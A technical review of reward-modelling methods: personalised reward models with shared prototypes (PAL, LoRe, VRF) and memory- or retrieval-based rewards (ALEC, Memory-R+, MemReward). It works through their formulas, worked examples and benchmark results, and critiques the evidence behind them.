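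$$z_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, g_k(x), \qquad r_i(x,y) = f(h(y)) \cdot z_i(x)$$

Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because PAL-A took more engineering effort to make it work well. They print PAL-B's probability formula with the two responses in the same order as in PAL-A's, which would favor the less similar response. This is probably a harmless mistake, since training can reverse the learned directions.

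PAL-B's score is also a weighted average of K separate scores, one per prototype. In PAL-A, the gap between two responses' scores is a weighted average of this kind if f is linear. In the example, the formal reply scores 1.22 higher for someone exactly at the first prototype and 1.18 lower for someone at the second. Anna's gap is 0.9 × 1.22 − 0.1 × 1.18 = 0.98. PAL is therefore close to having K reward models and learning how much each person agrees with each one.

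### Adding a new person

When a new person arrives, PAL freezes the network and the prototypes and fits only that person's K weights to a few comparisons. With two prototypes, this means fitting a single number. If a new person faces ten choices like the one above and picks the formal reply in four of them, the best-fitting gap is ln(4/6), or −0.41, which gives a weight of 0.32 on the first prototype. After only one comparison, the fit would put all the weight on one prototype, so a very short history can mislead. For a person with no history, Chen and colleagues suggest starting from the average of the known users.

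The person's weights work like an entry in a store. A developer can add, refit or delete them without touching anyone else's.

Chen and colleagues also prove two results about how many comparisons this takes. They assume that f is linear, that there are fewer prototypes than people or embedding numbers, and that the compared items are random points on a sphere. Let N be the number of people in training, m the number of comparisons from each, and D the number of numbers in an embedding. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable by at most about

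$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + KD + KN}{Nm}} \;\;\text{(known people)}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}} \;\;\text{(new people)}$$

If N is at least about D², the bound for known people shrinks to √(K/m). The number of comparisons each person has to make then grows with K, the number of prototypes. In an earlier analysis without prototypes, it grew with D, the size of the embedding. K might be 2, while D is usually in the hundreds or thousands, so each person has to make far fewer comparisons.

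The condition on N is hard to meet, though. With embeddings of 768 numbers, D² is about 590,000, while PRISM has about 1,500 participants. At that scale, the D²/N term alone contributes about 20 to the bound for new people. The loss in these theorems never exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for a dataset of that size. The theorems are more useful as a description of how the need for data grows. They also compare PAL only with the best mixture of K prototypes, which may itself fit some people badly.

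### PAL's own experiments

The main test used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the disagreement was artificial. An earlier team had assigned a majority of the ten most active labellers a preference for longer summaries and the rest a preference for shorter ones. For new people, Chen and colleagues took 31 other labellers, randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries, and relabelled their choices to match.

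One study compared PAL with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and with P-DPO, a personalised version of DPO. PAL used two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new person.

| Method | Accuracy, people in training (%) | Accuracy, new people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| P-DPO | 91.0 | 55.3 |
| PAL-A | 90.0 | 73.4 |
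| PAL-B | 92.8 | 91.6 |

The 36-point lead over P-DPO on new people is not very informative, because P-DPO treats all newcomers alike and cannot adapt to them. A better control is PAL-B with one prototype, which got only 60.0% on the people in training. Adding a second prototype raised that by nearly 33 points, but the task had exactly two opposite tastes. A newcomer has to reveal only whether they like long or short summaries, which probably explains why going from 10 to 100 comparisons raised PAL-B's accuracy by just 0.3 points.

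Training these PAL models also updated the underlying language model. When Chen and colleagues froze it and trained only the small network on top, PAL-B's accuracy fell to 79.5% for known people and 74.9% for new ones. PAL-A's accuracy was 52.9%, barely better than guessing, on one frozen language model and 73.0% on another, so embedding quality matters a great deal.

In their other tests with several tastes, the researchers planted the disagreement too:

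- **Coloured images.** They applied red or blue filters to images and assigned each group of users a favourite colour. PAL-B predicted 95.2% of choices by people in training, compared with 75.4% for a reward model with one taste for all.
- **Simulated points.** With three true groups, accuracy was 72.2% with one prototype, 84.0% with two and 91.3% with three. In another simulation, about 40 comparisons were enough for a new person to get roughly the accuracy of a known one.
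- **Personas.** Simulated users agreed or disagreed with statements about interests such as art or mathematics. Accuracy approached 100% as the number of prototypes approached the true number of personas, provided there were enough comparisons per user. New users needed more comparisons when there were more prototypes, as the theorems predict.

Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real choices between generated images, where it beat a much larger model by about 2 points. But they used only one prototype, so the test doesn't show whether prototypes can represent people who disagree. The labellers had followed a strict rubric and agreed on 94% of the image pairs that more than one of them judged. Chen and colleagues blame such rubrics for a shortage of data on real differences in taste.

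### How PAL does on real disagreement

Lee and colleagues later compared PAL with other personalised reward models on three datasets where people differ in less tidy ways, using Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as the base for every method. PersonalLLM has simulated users, each a weighted mixture of ten published reward models. The Reddit summaries here are labelled with the labellers' own choices. PRISM has real people with only a few conversations each. The table gives percentage accuracy for known and new people in the PersonalLLM setting with the most varied users and the Reddit setting with 150 pairs per known person.

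| Method | PersonalLLM, known | PersonalLLM, new | Reddit, known | Reddit, new | PRISM, known | PRISM, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 90.3 | 90.5 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| PAL | 88.8 | 89.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.4 | 88.6 | 62.3 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| VRF | 95.6 | 95.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 61.6 |

PAL gains 33 points on the planted test but only 0.2 to 0.8 points on real people, about the size of the variation between runs (0.4 to 0.9 points). On PersonalLLM, it does worse than the plain model.

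*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) drops ideal points, learns K scoring functions directly, and gives each person a weighted average of them. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of this. They reported 71.0% on new people in PRISM, compared with 59.0% for PAL and 61.0% for a plain model, which would have been strong evidence for sharing a small set of scoring functions.

That figure is unreliable. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRe's released code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a list. This added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected responses, so a model could tell them from the preferred ones by formatting alone. With the formatting fixed, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the pretrained reward model it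 started from. In private correspondence, LoRe's developers attributed their higher published numbers to this bug. Bose and colleagues compared all the methods on the same embeddings, so their figures for PAL may be inflated too.

VRF is Lee and colleagues' own method, and the only one in the table that clearly beats the plain model everywhere. It keeps the K shared scoring functions but changes how a person gets their weights. A network takes each of the person's past comparisons and outputs an estimate of their taste and a variance. VRF then combines the estimates so that the more certain ones count for more. For example, estimates of 0 and 1 with variances of 1 and 0.25 combine to 0.8 with a variance of 0.2. Each scoring function has a prototype with its own position and spread, and a softmax over distances to these prototypes gives the weights.

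VRF also makes more cautious predictions when the scoring functions disagree. Suppose one function, with weight 0.75, scores a response 2 higher than the alternative, and another, with weight 0.25, scores it 2 lower. The average lead is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance that the response is preferred, but VRF lowers this to 66%. Adding a person takes VRF 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has read their comparisons, while PAL, LoRe and a related method, PReF, need around 100 milliseconds to fit the weights. When new people in PRISM supplied only one comparison, PAL came closest to VRF, at 1.9 points behind.

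Several other methods share a large part of the reward model across users and keep a small part for each person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses shared features and a short weight vector for each user. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) shares one matrix among everyone's fine-tuned models. PReF, from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), chooses which pairs to show a new user based on its uncertainty about the answer, then fits the user's weights by logistic regression. In Lee and colleagues' PersonalLLM test, PReF reached 94.4% on known users but 81.1% on new ones, well below the plain model.

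### Is the disagreement there to be learned?

In the method of Eldagla and colleagues, each person's weights are a shared set plus a personal deviation, and the weights may be negative. After training, the researchers set every deviation to zero to measure how much the personal part contributed. On Community Alignment, a large preference survey covering five countries, this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The method was 3 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model, but all of that gain came from the shared weights. Fitting deviations for 60 new people never beat giving them the shared weights, and with five comparisons each it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 pairs made no difference, and the researchers found no reliable gain from personal deviations on PRISM either.

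The method finds personal tastes when they are strong. On simulated users who often wanted opposite things, its accuracy was 91% when each user had their own direction and 52% when all users shared one. When the researchers added artificial opposite tastes to PRISM's real embeddings, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

The researchers don't claim that everyone has the same tastes. Their embeddings came from a frozen reward model trained to give one score for everyone, which may have discarded much of the information that distinguishes people. Lee and colleagues trained the whole language model, which may be why VRF gained about 1.5 to 2 points over the plain model on PRISM. But they compared VRF with a separately trained plain model and didn't switch off the personal weights in VRF itself, so some of the gain could come from better training in general. On current evidence, personal weights help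 a lot when people hold clear and opposite preferences, but add a couple of points at most on the public datasets of real people.

### What a prototype of a taste means

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes PAL's prototypes as capturing fundamental preference profiles. In simulations, the prototypes land near the true groups if PAL has the right number of them. If it has too few, the result depends on how people's preferences are distributed. For example, when simulated people were mixtures of three tastes and PAL had two prototypes, the prototypes settled near two of the tastes and neglected the third. With real people, nobody knows the right number. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that group-based methods assume stable, coherent groups, which real preferences may not form.

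A prototype can fit the data well without corresponding to any group of people. Suppose everyone's ideal point lies between 0.4 and 0.6 on a line. Prototypes at 0 and 1 can represent everyone, and so can prototypes at 0.3 and 0.7. A person at 0.4 has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the wider pair and 0.75 and 0.25 on the narrower pair, and both pairs give that person identical scores. So a weight of 0.4 has no fixed meaning, and two training runs could produce different "groups" with the same predictions. Eldagla and colleagues prove a stronger version of this result for their own method, where negative weights let even more sets of components give the same predictions. They therefore interpret only the blended directions, not the individual components.

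Naming a direction is also unreliable. A common approach is to have a language model write pairs of texts that differ in one quality, such as confidence, and measure the direction in which the embeddings move. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models the same instructions for writing these pairs. The two models' directions for the same quality had an average cosine similarity of 0.67. For repetitiveness it was −0.25, so whether a reward model seems to favour or penalise repetition can depend on which language model wrote the texts.

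PAL can't represent an ideal point outside the region that its prototypes enclose, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, someone who wants replies that are both formal and detailed might have an ideal point at (1, 1). If the prototypes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), PAL can place that person only on the line between them, where the closest point is (0.5, 0.5). Both prototypes give a reply at (0.5, 0.5) a reward 0.5 higher than a reply at (1, 1). The person's predicted gap is a weighted average of the prototypes' gaps, so PAL gives the reply at (1, 1) a 38% chance of being preferred, whatever the weights. More comparisons can't fix this, because they change only the weights.

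Whole populations could fall outside the region in this way. *PRISM-X* (2026) cites evidence that Reddit users reward informality while PRISM's participants dislike it, so prototypes learned on one group might not be able to represent the other's preferences. A developer could identify such people by checking whether the model still mispredicts their comparisons after fitting their weights. Chen and colleagues suggest learning new prototypes as new people arrive, but leave this for future work. A new prototype in PAL-A has as many numbers as an embedding, so learning one would take more than the ten comparisons that worked for the summaries, unless enough newcomers share the missing preference for their comparisons to be pooled.

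## How can a response be scored from its nearest stored examples?

Proto-RM and PAL must learn their prototypes before they can score a response. A reward model can avoid this by storing each past case in full with the value someone gave it, then scoring a new response from the values of the most similar cases. It needs only a network that produces embeddings and a store of judged cases.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

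The model embeds the new response, usually together with its prompt, and finds the k stored items with the highest cosine similarity to it. The score is the average of their values, weighted by similarity:

$$\hat v(s) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos(s, s_i)\, v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos(s, s_i)}$$

Here s is the new embedding, s_i is a stored embedding and v_i is its value. Suppose the three nearest items have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and values of 1, 0 and 1. The score is (0.9 + 0 + 0.5) / 2.2 = 0.64. Plain nearest-neighbour voting, which Luo and colleagues use as a baseline for MemReward, gives each neighbour equal weight.

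The weights matter little in this example, since a plain average gives 0.67. The number of neighbours, k, matters more. With k = 1 the response would score 1, and with k = 2 it would score 0.53. A small k makes the score depend heavily on single cases and their labelling errors. A larger k averages out the errors but brings in cases that are less and less like the response. If k were the size of the whole store, nearly every response would get the same score.

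*LM-mixup* (2025), a method for generating extra training text, corrects for labelling errors more directly. It stores about 100,000 texts rated by ChatGPT-4o-mini and estimates how often a text with one true rating has neighbours with another. It also accounts for how common good texts are. Suppose that good texts have good-rated neighbours 80% of the time and bad texts have them 30% of the time, and that two of a new text's three neighbours are rated good. If good and bad texts are equally common, the odds that the new text is good are 0.8² × 0.2 to 0.3² × 0.7, which is a probability of 67%. If only 30% of texts are good, the probability falls to 47%. The method then converts the expected rating into a training reward of 1, 0.3 or 0.

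The encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, determines which responses count as similar. Two answers to the same question may have the same neighbours even if one is much better, and then their scores differ only because of the weights. For example, if two neighbours have values of 1 and 0, an answer with similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 to them scores 0.53, and one with similarities of 0.88 and 0.82 scores 0.52.

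Like Proto-RM's softmax, the formula doesn't show when the store has no example similar to the response. Similarities of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.05 would give the same score of 0.64, so a developer would have to check the highest similarity as well.

### How ALEC fills its store

ALEC, the method of Do and colleagues, applies the rule to text that a language model is still writing. Each key in the store is the embedding of a prompt plus the reply so far, and each value is an estimate of how good the finished reply will be. The estimates come from an existing reward model, which Do and colleagues call the true reward model. It stands in for a human expert and scores only finished replies. To get the value for an earlier stage of a reply, ALEC multiplies the final score by 0.9 for each remaining step. If a reply takes three steps and scores 2, the stored values are 1.62, 1.8 and 2.

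ALEC builds the store from training prompts, one at a time:

1. It ranks the remaining prompts by their estimated value plus 0.1 times the variance of their neighbours' values, and takes the highest.
2. The language model writes a reply in steps. At each step it samples 15 continuations, and ALEC usually keeps the one with the highest estimated value. It makes a random choice 30% of the time, to avoid settling too early on one kind of reply.
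3. The true reward model scores the finished reply, which uses one call.
4. ALEC stores every stage of the reply with its value. It also moves the values of stored neighbours towards the new value if their similarity is at least 0.7.

The last step lets new evidence correct old entries. Suppose a stored item has a value of 0.2, a new neighbour arrives with a value of 1, and the item receives 53% of the update because another stored item is nearly as close. With ALEC's update rate of 0.5, the item's value rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.53, to 0.41.

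Do and colleagues call this confidence-based writing, and their ablation suggests it matters a lot. On the harmlessness task with Llama-2, full ALEC beat the unaided language model 60.9% of the time. Adding items without updating their neighbours lowered this to 53.5%. Choosing prompts by estimated value alone, without the variance, lowered it to 43.6%, which is worse than using no memory. The 17-point effect is surprising, since the variance has a weight of only 0.1. Do and colleagues suspect that early samples biased the later estimates.

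The store mixes scores from many prompts, so a reply could get a high estimate just because its neighbours answered prompts on which every reply scores high. Do and colleagues don't adjust the scores for this.

### How ALEC chooses text

To answer a new prompt, the language model again samples 15 continuations at each step, and ALEC estimates the value of each from its five nearest stored items. ALEC keeps the continuation with the highest estimate if that estimate exceeds the second-highest by more than 0.1 times the standard deviation of all the estimates. Otherwise it keeps the continuation with the highest probability under the language model. The language model's weights never change.

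For example, if the estimates are 0.64, 0.60 and 0.30, their standard deviation is 0.15, and the highest estimate's lead of 0.04 exceeds the threshold of 0.015. If they are 0.64, 0.63 and 0.30, the lead is only 0.01, which is too small.

This check is lenient. If the 15 estimates were random draws from a normal distribution, the highest would pass about four times in five. The check also compares the candidates only with each other, so it can't detect when all of them are far from every stored example. Raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.5 changed the win rate by 0.2 points.

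Selecting among samples limits how far the text can drift from what the language model would normally write. The drift, measured by the same divergence as the policy's training penalty, is at most ln K − (K − 1)/K per step for K candidates, or 1.8 for 15 candidates. This limit adds up across steps, so a 240-token reply written in six steps of 40 tokens can drift by up to 10.6, compared with 1.8 if it is written in one step. The store's errors can therefore do more damage when ALEC intervenes more often.

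Filling the store took at most 1,000 calls to the true reward model, and answering new prompts takes none. This would save a lot of work if a person were giving the rewards, but Do and colleagues used small networks instead, which a developer could run thousands of times with little computation.

### ALEC's results

Do and colleagues tested three tasks, each with its own store. Two use HH-RLHF conversations, one judged on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness, and the third uses summaries of Reddit posts. They measured the win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the true reward model scores a method's reply above the unaided language model's reply. No method used more than 1,000 scored samples. DPO fine-tuned the language model, while three rivals (FUDGE, Controlled Decoding and ARGS) trained a separate network to score unfinished text. The table gives win rates in per cent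 for replies written in steps of up to 256 tokens. Each row includes the best of the seven rival results.

| Language model | Task | Random choice | Best rival | ALEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Harmless | 45.5 | 53.4 (ARGS) | 60.9 |
| | Helpful | 46.2 | 50.8 (ARGS) | 61.6 |
| | Summaries | 51.1 | 53.4 (ARGS) | 52.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | Harmless | 49.7 | 61.7 (ARGS) | 73.4 |
| | Helpful | 48.5 | 53.6 (DPO) | 54.4 |
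| | Summaries | 49.4 | 59.9 (Controlled Decoding) | 51.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Harmless | 49.7 | 56.7 (ARGS) | 56.9 |
| | Helpful | 48.2 | 53.6 (DPO) | 51.9 |
| | Summaries | 48.3 | 57.2 (Controlled Decoding) | 55.8 |

Random choice among the candidates should win about half the time, but its win rate ranges from 45.5% to 51.1%, so differences of a few points may be noise. ALEC has the highest win rate in only five of the nine rows, and two of those leads are under a point, although Do and colleagues say its win rates are consistently the highest.

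ALEC seldom does badly. Averaged over the three tasks, it won 58.4%, 59.8% and 54.9% of comparisons on the three language models, while the best rival on each won 52.2%, 50.9% and 50.6%. ARGS and Controlled Decoding won only 31–33% on helpfulness with Mistral, so their trained scorers made the replies worse. These results support the idea that 1,000 scores are too few to train a scorer but enough to fill a useful store. On two models with 13 billion weights, ALEC also won more than half the time on every task, though by only 1.4 to 2.4 points on summaries.

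The gains depend a good deal on k, the number of neighbours. On harmlessness with Vicuna, the win rate was 61.8% with three neighbours, 73.4% with five and 65.6% with ten. Do and colleagues used five in their main experiments. Such a sharp peak is probably partly due to chance, and with ten neighbours ALEC's lead over ARGS would shrink from almost 12 points to 4.

When ALEC used embeddings from Llama-2 itself instead of a sentence encoder, its win rates fell to 54.3% on harmlessness, 56.1% on helpfulness and 50.4% on summaries.

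The most revealing ablation of ALEC replaces the nearest stored items with the farthest. With Llama-2 and 40-token steps, the farthest items still won 56.8% on both harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 60.9% and 61.8% for the nearest items and 44.0% and 42.3% for random choice. About three quarters of the improvement over random choice therefore didn't require similar cases. One possible reason is that even distant items can show whether a reply is closer to the high-scoring or the low-scoring part of the store, which a simple trained scorer might also learn.

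When Do and colleagues let the true reward model choose the best of several Vicuna replies, the win rates were 86–88% on all three tasks. With its store, ALEC achieved about 65% of the reward model's gain over a 50% baseline on harmlessness, 12% on helpfulness and 4% on summaries.

Each of these win rates comes from the same reward model that scored the stored examples. The three reward models pick the reply that people preferred in only about 73% of pairs, so a high win rate could partly reflect their mistakes. Do and colleagues therefore also had Command-R+, a large language model, judge replies to 200 prompts per task. ALEC won more often than it lost in all nine comparisons with three rivals. Its leads were smallest on harmlessness, where it beat FUDGE on 12% of prompts, lost on 9% and tied on the rest. On helpfulness, it beat FUDGE on 53% and lost on 11%.

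In one example of an improvement, Llama-2 is asked "How often do you need your eyes checked?" On its own, it replies that it is an AI without eyes, but with ALEC it explains how often adults should have an eye examination.

Do and colleagues don't report pairwise accuracy for the store itself. They could have used it to rank the human-labelled pairs in these datasets, which would have shown how well it predicts people's choices.

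### Rewarding resemblance to past successes

A store of examples can also supply rewards during policy training. Le, Do and colleagues (2025) use one in *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* to train very small language models on mathematics. A checker rewards only correct final answers, and small models often get every rollout wrong. GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts with the same score.

Their method, Memory-R+, adds a reward that can distinguish one wrong answer from another. It keeps separate stores of past successes and past failures, organised by question, with up to 100 responses for each. For a new question, it finds the K most similar stored questions and retrieves their responses. The reward for resembling successes is

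$$R_{\text{exploit}} = -\lVert a - c \rVert$$

where a is the embedding of the new response and c is the average embedding of the retrieved successes. This average is much like the prototype of a prototypical network, except that Memory-R+ builds a new one for every question. The reward for differing from failures depends on the most similar retrieved failure f:

$$R_{\text{explore}} = 1 - \max_f \cos(a, f)$$

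The two rewards have different ranges, so Memory-R+ rescales each one using the lowest and highest values among its last 100 rewards:

$$\hat R = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose a response lies 0.4 from the average success, and recent distances ranged from 0.2 to 1.0. Its rescaled reward is (−0.4 + 1.0) / 0.8 = 0.75. If its similarity to the closest failure is 0.9, its second reward is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If recent values of that reward ranged from 0.05 to 0.45, the rescaled value is (0.1 − 0.05) / 0.4 = 0.125. Memory-R+ adds both rescaled rewards to the checker's reward, with equal weight.

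If a correct answer earns 1 from the checker, the memory can add as much as 2, so a wrong answer that resembles past successes can score higher than a correct one with an unusual approach. Rescaling can also magnify trivial differences. If recent responses were all about equally far from the average success, a difference of 0.01 in distance could change the score by a whole point.

Le and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, using one retrieved question (K = 1), and tested them on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. The table gives percentage accuracy at the end of training, averaged over three runs. All the trained models got rewards for correctness and for format, such as putting the answer between the required tags.

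| Model | Test | Before training | No further reward | Plus length reward | Plus resembling successes | Plus both memory rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 27.8 | 27.5 | 29.4 | 33.0 | 33.7 |
| | MATH-500 | 20.0 | 18.7 | 22.7 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| Falcon3-1B | GSM8K | 32.9 | 10.9 | 35.3 | 34.6 | 34.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 12.2 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 12.9 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 26.3 | 36.2 | 37.6 | 38.7 | 40.5 |
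| | MATH-500 | 17.4 | 15.2 | 18.5 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The memory rewards beat ordinary training in every comparison, partly because ordinary training sometimes collapsed. With ordinary training, for example, Falcon3 learned to satisfy the format rewards but got much worse at mathematics. Le and colleagues saw no collapse in any Memory-R+ run on GSM8K.

But the length reward, which needs no memory, did better than the two memory rewards combined in three of the six rows. Adding a penalty for resembling failures to the reward for resembling successes raised accuracy by at most 1.8 points, and twice lowered it slightly. On AIME24, a much harder competition, no method averaged more than 4.4%, or little more than one problem in 30.

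In a second experiment, Le and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems. With K = 20, Memory-R+ beat the other methods by about 5 points on GSM8K and 4 on MATH-500. Le and colleagues compared four values of K on these tests. With K = 1, the final MATH-500 accuracy was 2.6 points lower, so some of the gain seems to depend on tuning K.

They also report that the trained Qwen model re-examined its work in 26 of 100 geometry answers, compared with 6 before training. But writing that an answer must be wrong doesn't show that a model has found its mistake. In one of their examples, the model gets a negative area, writes that this must be wrong, and then repeats the calculation and gets the same result.

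Memory-R+ fills both stores using a checker that has the correct answers, and it doesn't predict human preferences. The memory only affects training, and the policy works without it afterward.

### New domains and larger stores

Neither study tests the rule on a new domain. Do and colleagues built and tested each store on the same task, and their plot of 50 test prompts from the harmlessness task shows that the prompts fall in or near dense regions of the store. A harder test would have used the helpfulness store to choose summaries. Le and colleagues tested on harder problems than those in training, but only in mathematics, and they tested the policy after the store was no longer in use. The policy's gains over the untrained models were smaller on MATH-500 (1.8 to 2.6 points) than on GSM8K for two of the three models.

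Storage grows in proportion to the number of items. ALEC's store took about 85 megabytes for 10,000 items, so a million would take about 8.5 gigabytes. One pass through GSM8K with 16 rollouts per question gives Memory-R+ about 120,000 responses to store. Memory-R+ limits growth by discarding the oldest entries when a store is full, including any rare cases among them.

An exact search compares the new embedding with every key, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of keys. With embeddings of 768 numbers, searching 10,000 items takes about 8 million multiplications, roughly a thousandth of what a language model with 7 billion weights needs to produce one token. This fits Do and colleagues' finding that the size of the store barely affected ALEC's running time. At 10 million items, each search would take about as much computation as producing a token, and ALEC makes 15 searches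 per step. Approximate methods are much faster because they search only part of the store, but they sometimes miss the closest match. Memory-R+ searches only the stored questions, of which GSM8K has 7,473, and then compares the new response with the few hundred or few thousand responses attached to the closest questions.

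## Can a graph of earlier answers supply missing rewards?

Memory-R+ needs a checker that has the correct answer to every training question. Developers often have answers for only some of their questions, because checking a mathematical proof, for example, can require an expert. MemReward, which Luo and colleagues presented in March 2026, trains a reward model on the labelled questions and uses it to predict the missing rewards. Most of these rewards indicate whether an answer is correct, but the researchers also tried the method on human preferences.

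### How GRPO uses a reward

MemReward's predictions go into GRPO. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) credits this algorithm to Shao and colleagues (2024) and notes that, unlike proximal policy optimisation, it needs no additional network to estimate how well an answer should be expected to do. The average reward of the group serves that purpose. The rescaled reward that GRPO calculates from it, as described earlier, is called the rollout's advantage, A. Each token in the rollout then contributes

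$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big)$$

to the quantity that training tries to raise. Here ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, the limits that Luo and colleagues chose, so making a token in a good rollout more probable stops paying once its probability has risen by 20%. GRPO averages these terms over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group, and subtracts the drift penalty. Luo and colleagues use eight rollouts per question and a light penalty (β = 0.001).

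If five of the eight rollouts are correct and earn 1, and the other three earn 0, the correct ones get an advantage of 0.77 and the wrong ones −1.29. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, point out that such groups are common even with a correct checker. A reward model therefore helps GRPO only if it can distinguish between rollouts of the same question. Predicting that most answers to a hard question will be wrong has no effect.

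### Building the graph

Before training starts, the policy writes eight rollouts for each labelled question, and a checker marks each final answer as correct or wrong. A small general-purpose network converts every question, every piece of reasoning and every answer into an embedding of 384 numbers. Each of these texts becomes a node in a graph, with three kinds of edge:

- **Question to question.** Each question links to the seven others whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to its own.
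- **Question to reasoning.** Each question links to the reasoning in its eight rollouts.
- **Reasoning to answer.** Each piece of reasoning links to the answer it led to.

A graph neural network then updates each node's embedding using the embeddings of the nodes linked to it. For a question q, the update is

$$h_q^{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_{q'} \alpha_{q'} W_{qq}\, h_{q'} + \sum_{t} \alpha_t W_{tq}\, h_t\Big]\Big)$$

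The first sum is over the linked questions and the second is over the question's own reasoning nodes. Each W is a learned matrix for one kind of edge, the α values are learned weights that set how much each neighbour counts, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The network updates reasoning nodes in the same way from their question and answer, and answer nodes from their reasoning. It does two rounds of updates.

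To score a rollout, the network compares the final embedding of the question with the final embeddings of the reasoning and the answer, joined end to end:

$$r = \frac{\phi_q(h_q) \cdot \phi_r([h_t \,\|\, h_a])}{\sqrt{d}} + b$$

The functions φ_q and φ_r are learned linear maps that turn each side into a vector of d numbers, and b is a learned constant. The logistic function σ turns r into an estimated probability that the rollout is correct. If the dot product is 3, d is 4 and b is −0.5, then r is 1 and the probability is 73%.

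Training minimises −ln σ(r) for correct rollouts and −ln(1 − σ(r)) for wrong ones, where r is the rollout's score. Because each rollout is labelled correct or wrong on its own, not by comparison with another, scores on different questions share a scale, which Bradley-Terry training can't guarantee.

### What the graph stores

Luo and colleagues describe the method as propagating rewards from labelled rollouts to unlabelled ones, but in their formulas the nodes hold only embeddings of text. The labels appear only in the training loss, so they influence a new score only through the network's learned weights. Correcting a wrong label would change no scores until somebody retrained the network. Retraining is quick, since loading the data, building the graph and training the network take 173 seconds in total on one graphics card. Unlike with ALEC, though, a person can't trace a score back to stored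 values.

The formulas also suggest how the network might tell good rollouts from bad ones. In the first round, each reasoning node takes in its own answer. In the second, the question node takes in all eight reasoning nodes, and through them some information about all eight answers. The score is a dot product between this mixture and the rollout's own embeddings, so the network could learn to score answers higher when they agree with most of the others. Agreement is often a good sign of correctness, and detecting it needs neither a memory nor similar questions. The researchers didn't compare MemReward with a majority vote among the eight answers, which would have tested this idea.

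### Supplying the missing rewards

During policy training, labelled questions keep their true rewards. For an unlabelled question, MemReward embeds the question and its new rollouts, links the question to its seven nearest neighbours in the graph, and runs the network. It then gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its estimated probability exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This adds only about three minutes to total training time.

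With the 3B policy, lowering the cut-off to 0.3 reduced the final score by 1.17 points, and raising it to 0.8 reduced the score by 0.53 points. The network stays frozen, although the policy's answers change during training.

### Results with a fifth of the labels

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights on ten datasets of mathematics, question answering and programming. The training used true rewards for 20% of the questions, and the methods compared differ in how they reward the other 80%. The table gives the percentage of 3,329 test questions that the trained policies answered correctly.

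| Rewards for the other 80% | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (those questions left out) | 62.72 | 75.67 |
| Self-training | | 72.55 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 63.29 | 75.72 |
| Label propagation | | 75.97 |
| Nearest-neighbour vote | 64.49 | 75.97 |
| MemReward | 68.10 | 77.02 |
| True rewards (the "Oracle") | 70.47 | 79.12 |

The headline claim is that MemReward reaches 97.3% of Oracle performance on the 3B model and 96.6% on the 1.5B model. But leaving out the unlabelled questions already gives 95.6% of Oracle performance on the 3B model and 89.0% on the 1.5B model. A more useful measure is how much of the available improvement the memory achieves:

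$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{MemReward} - \text{labelled part only}}{\text{Oracle} - \text{labelled part only}}$$

For the 3B model this is 1.35 / 3.45, or 39%. For the 1.5B model it is 5.38 / 7.75, or 69%.

On the 3B model, MemReward's policy correctly answered 246 questions that the labelled-only policy got wrong, while the labelled-only policy correctly answered 201 that MemReward's got wrong. The gain is 1.35 points, with a margin of error of 1.24 under the paired test described earlier, so it is only just distinguishable from luck in the choice of test questions. Scores also varied between training runs. The researchers report a standard deviation of 0.67 to 0.78 points over six runs, and that the gain is statistically significant across runs.

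They also say the average scores are means over the six runs. Yet every dataset score for MemReward and for labelled-only training matches a whole number of correct answers (92.89% is 418 out of 450), and these scores combine to give exactly the published averages. The averages therefore probably come from a single run.

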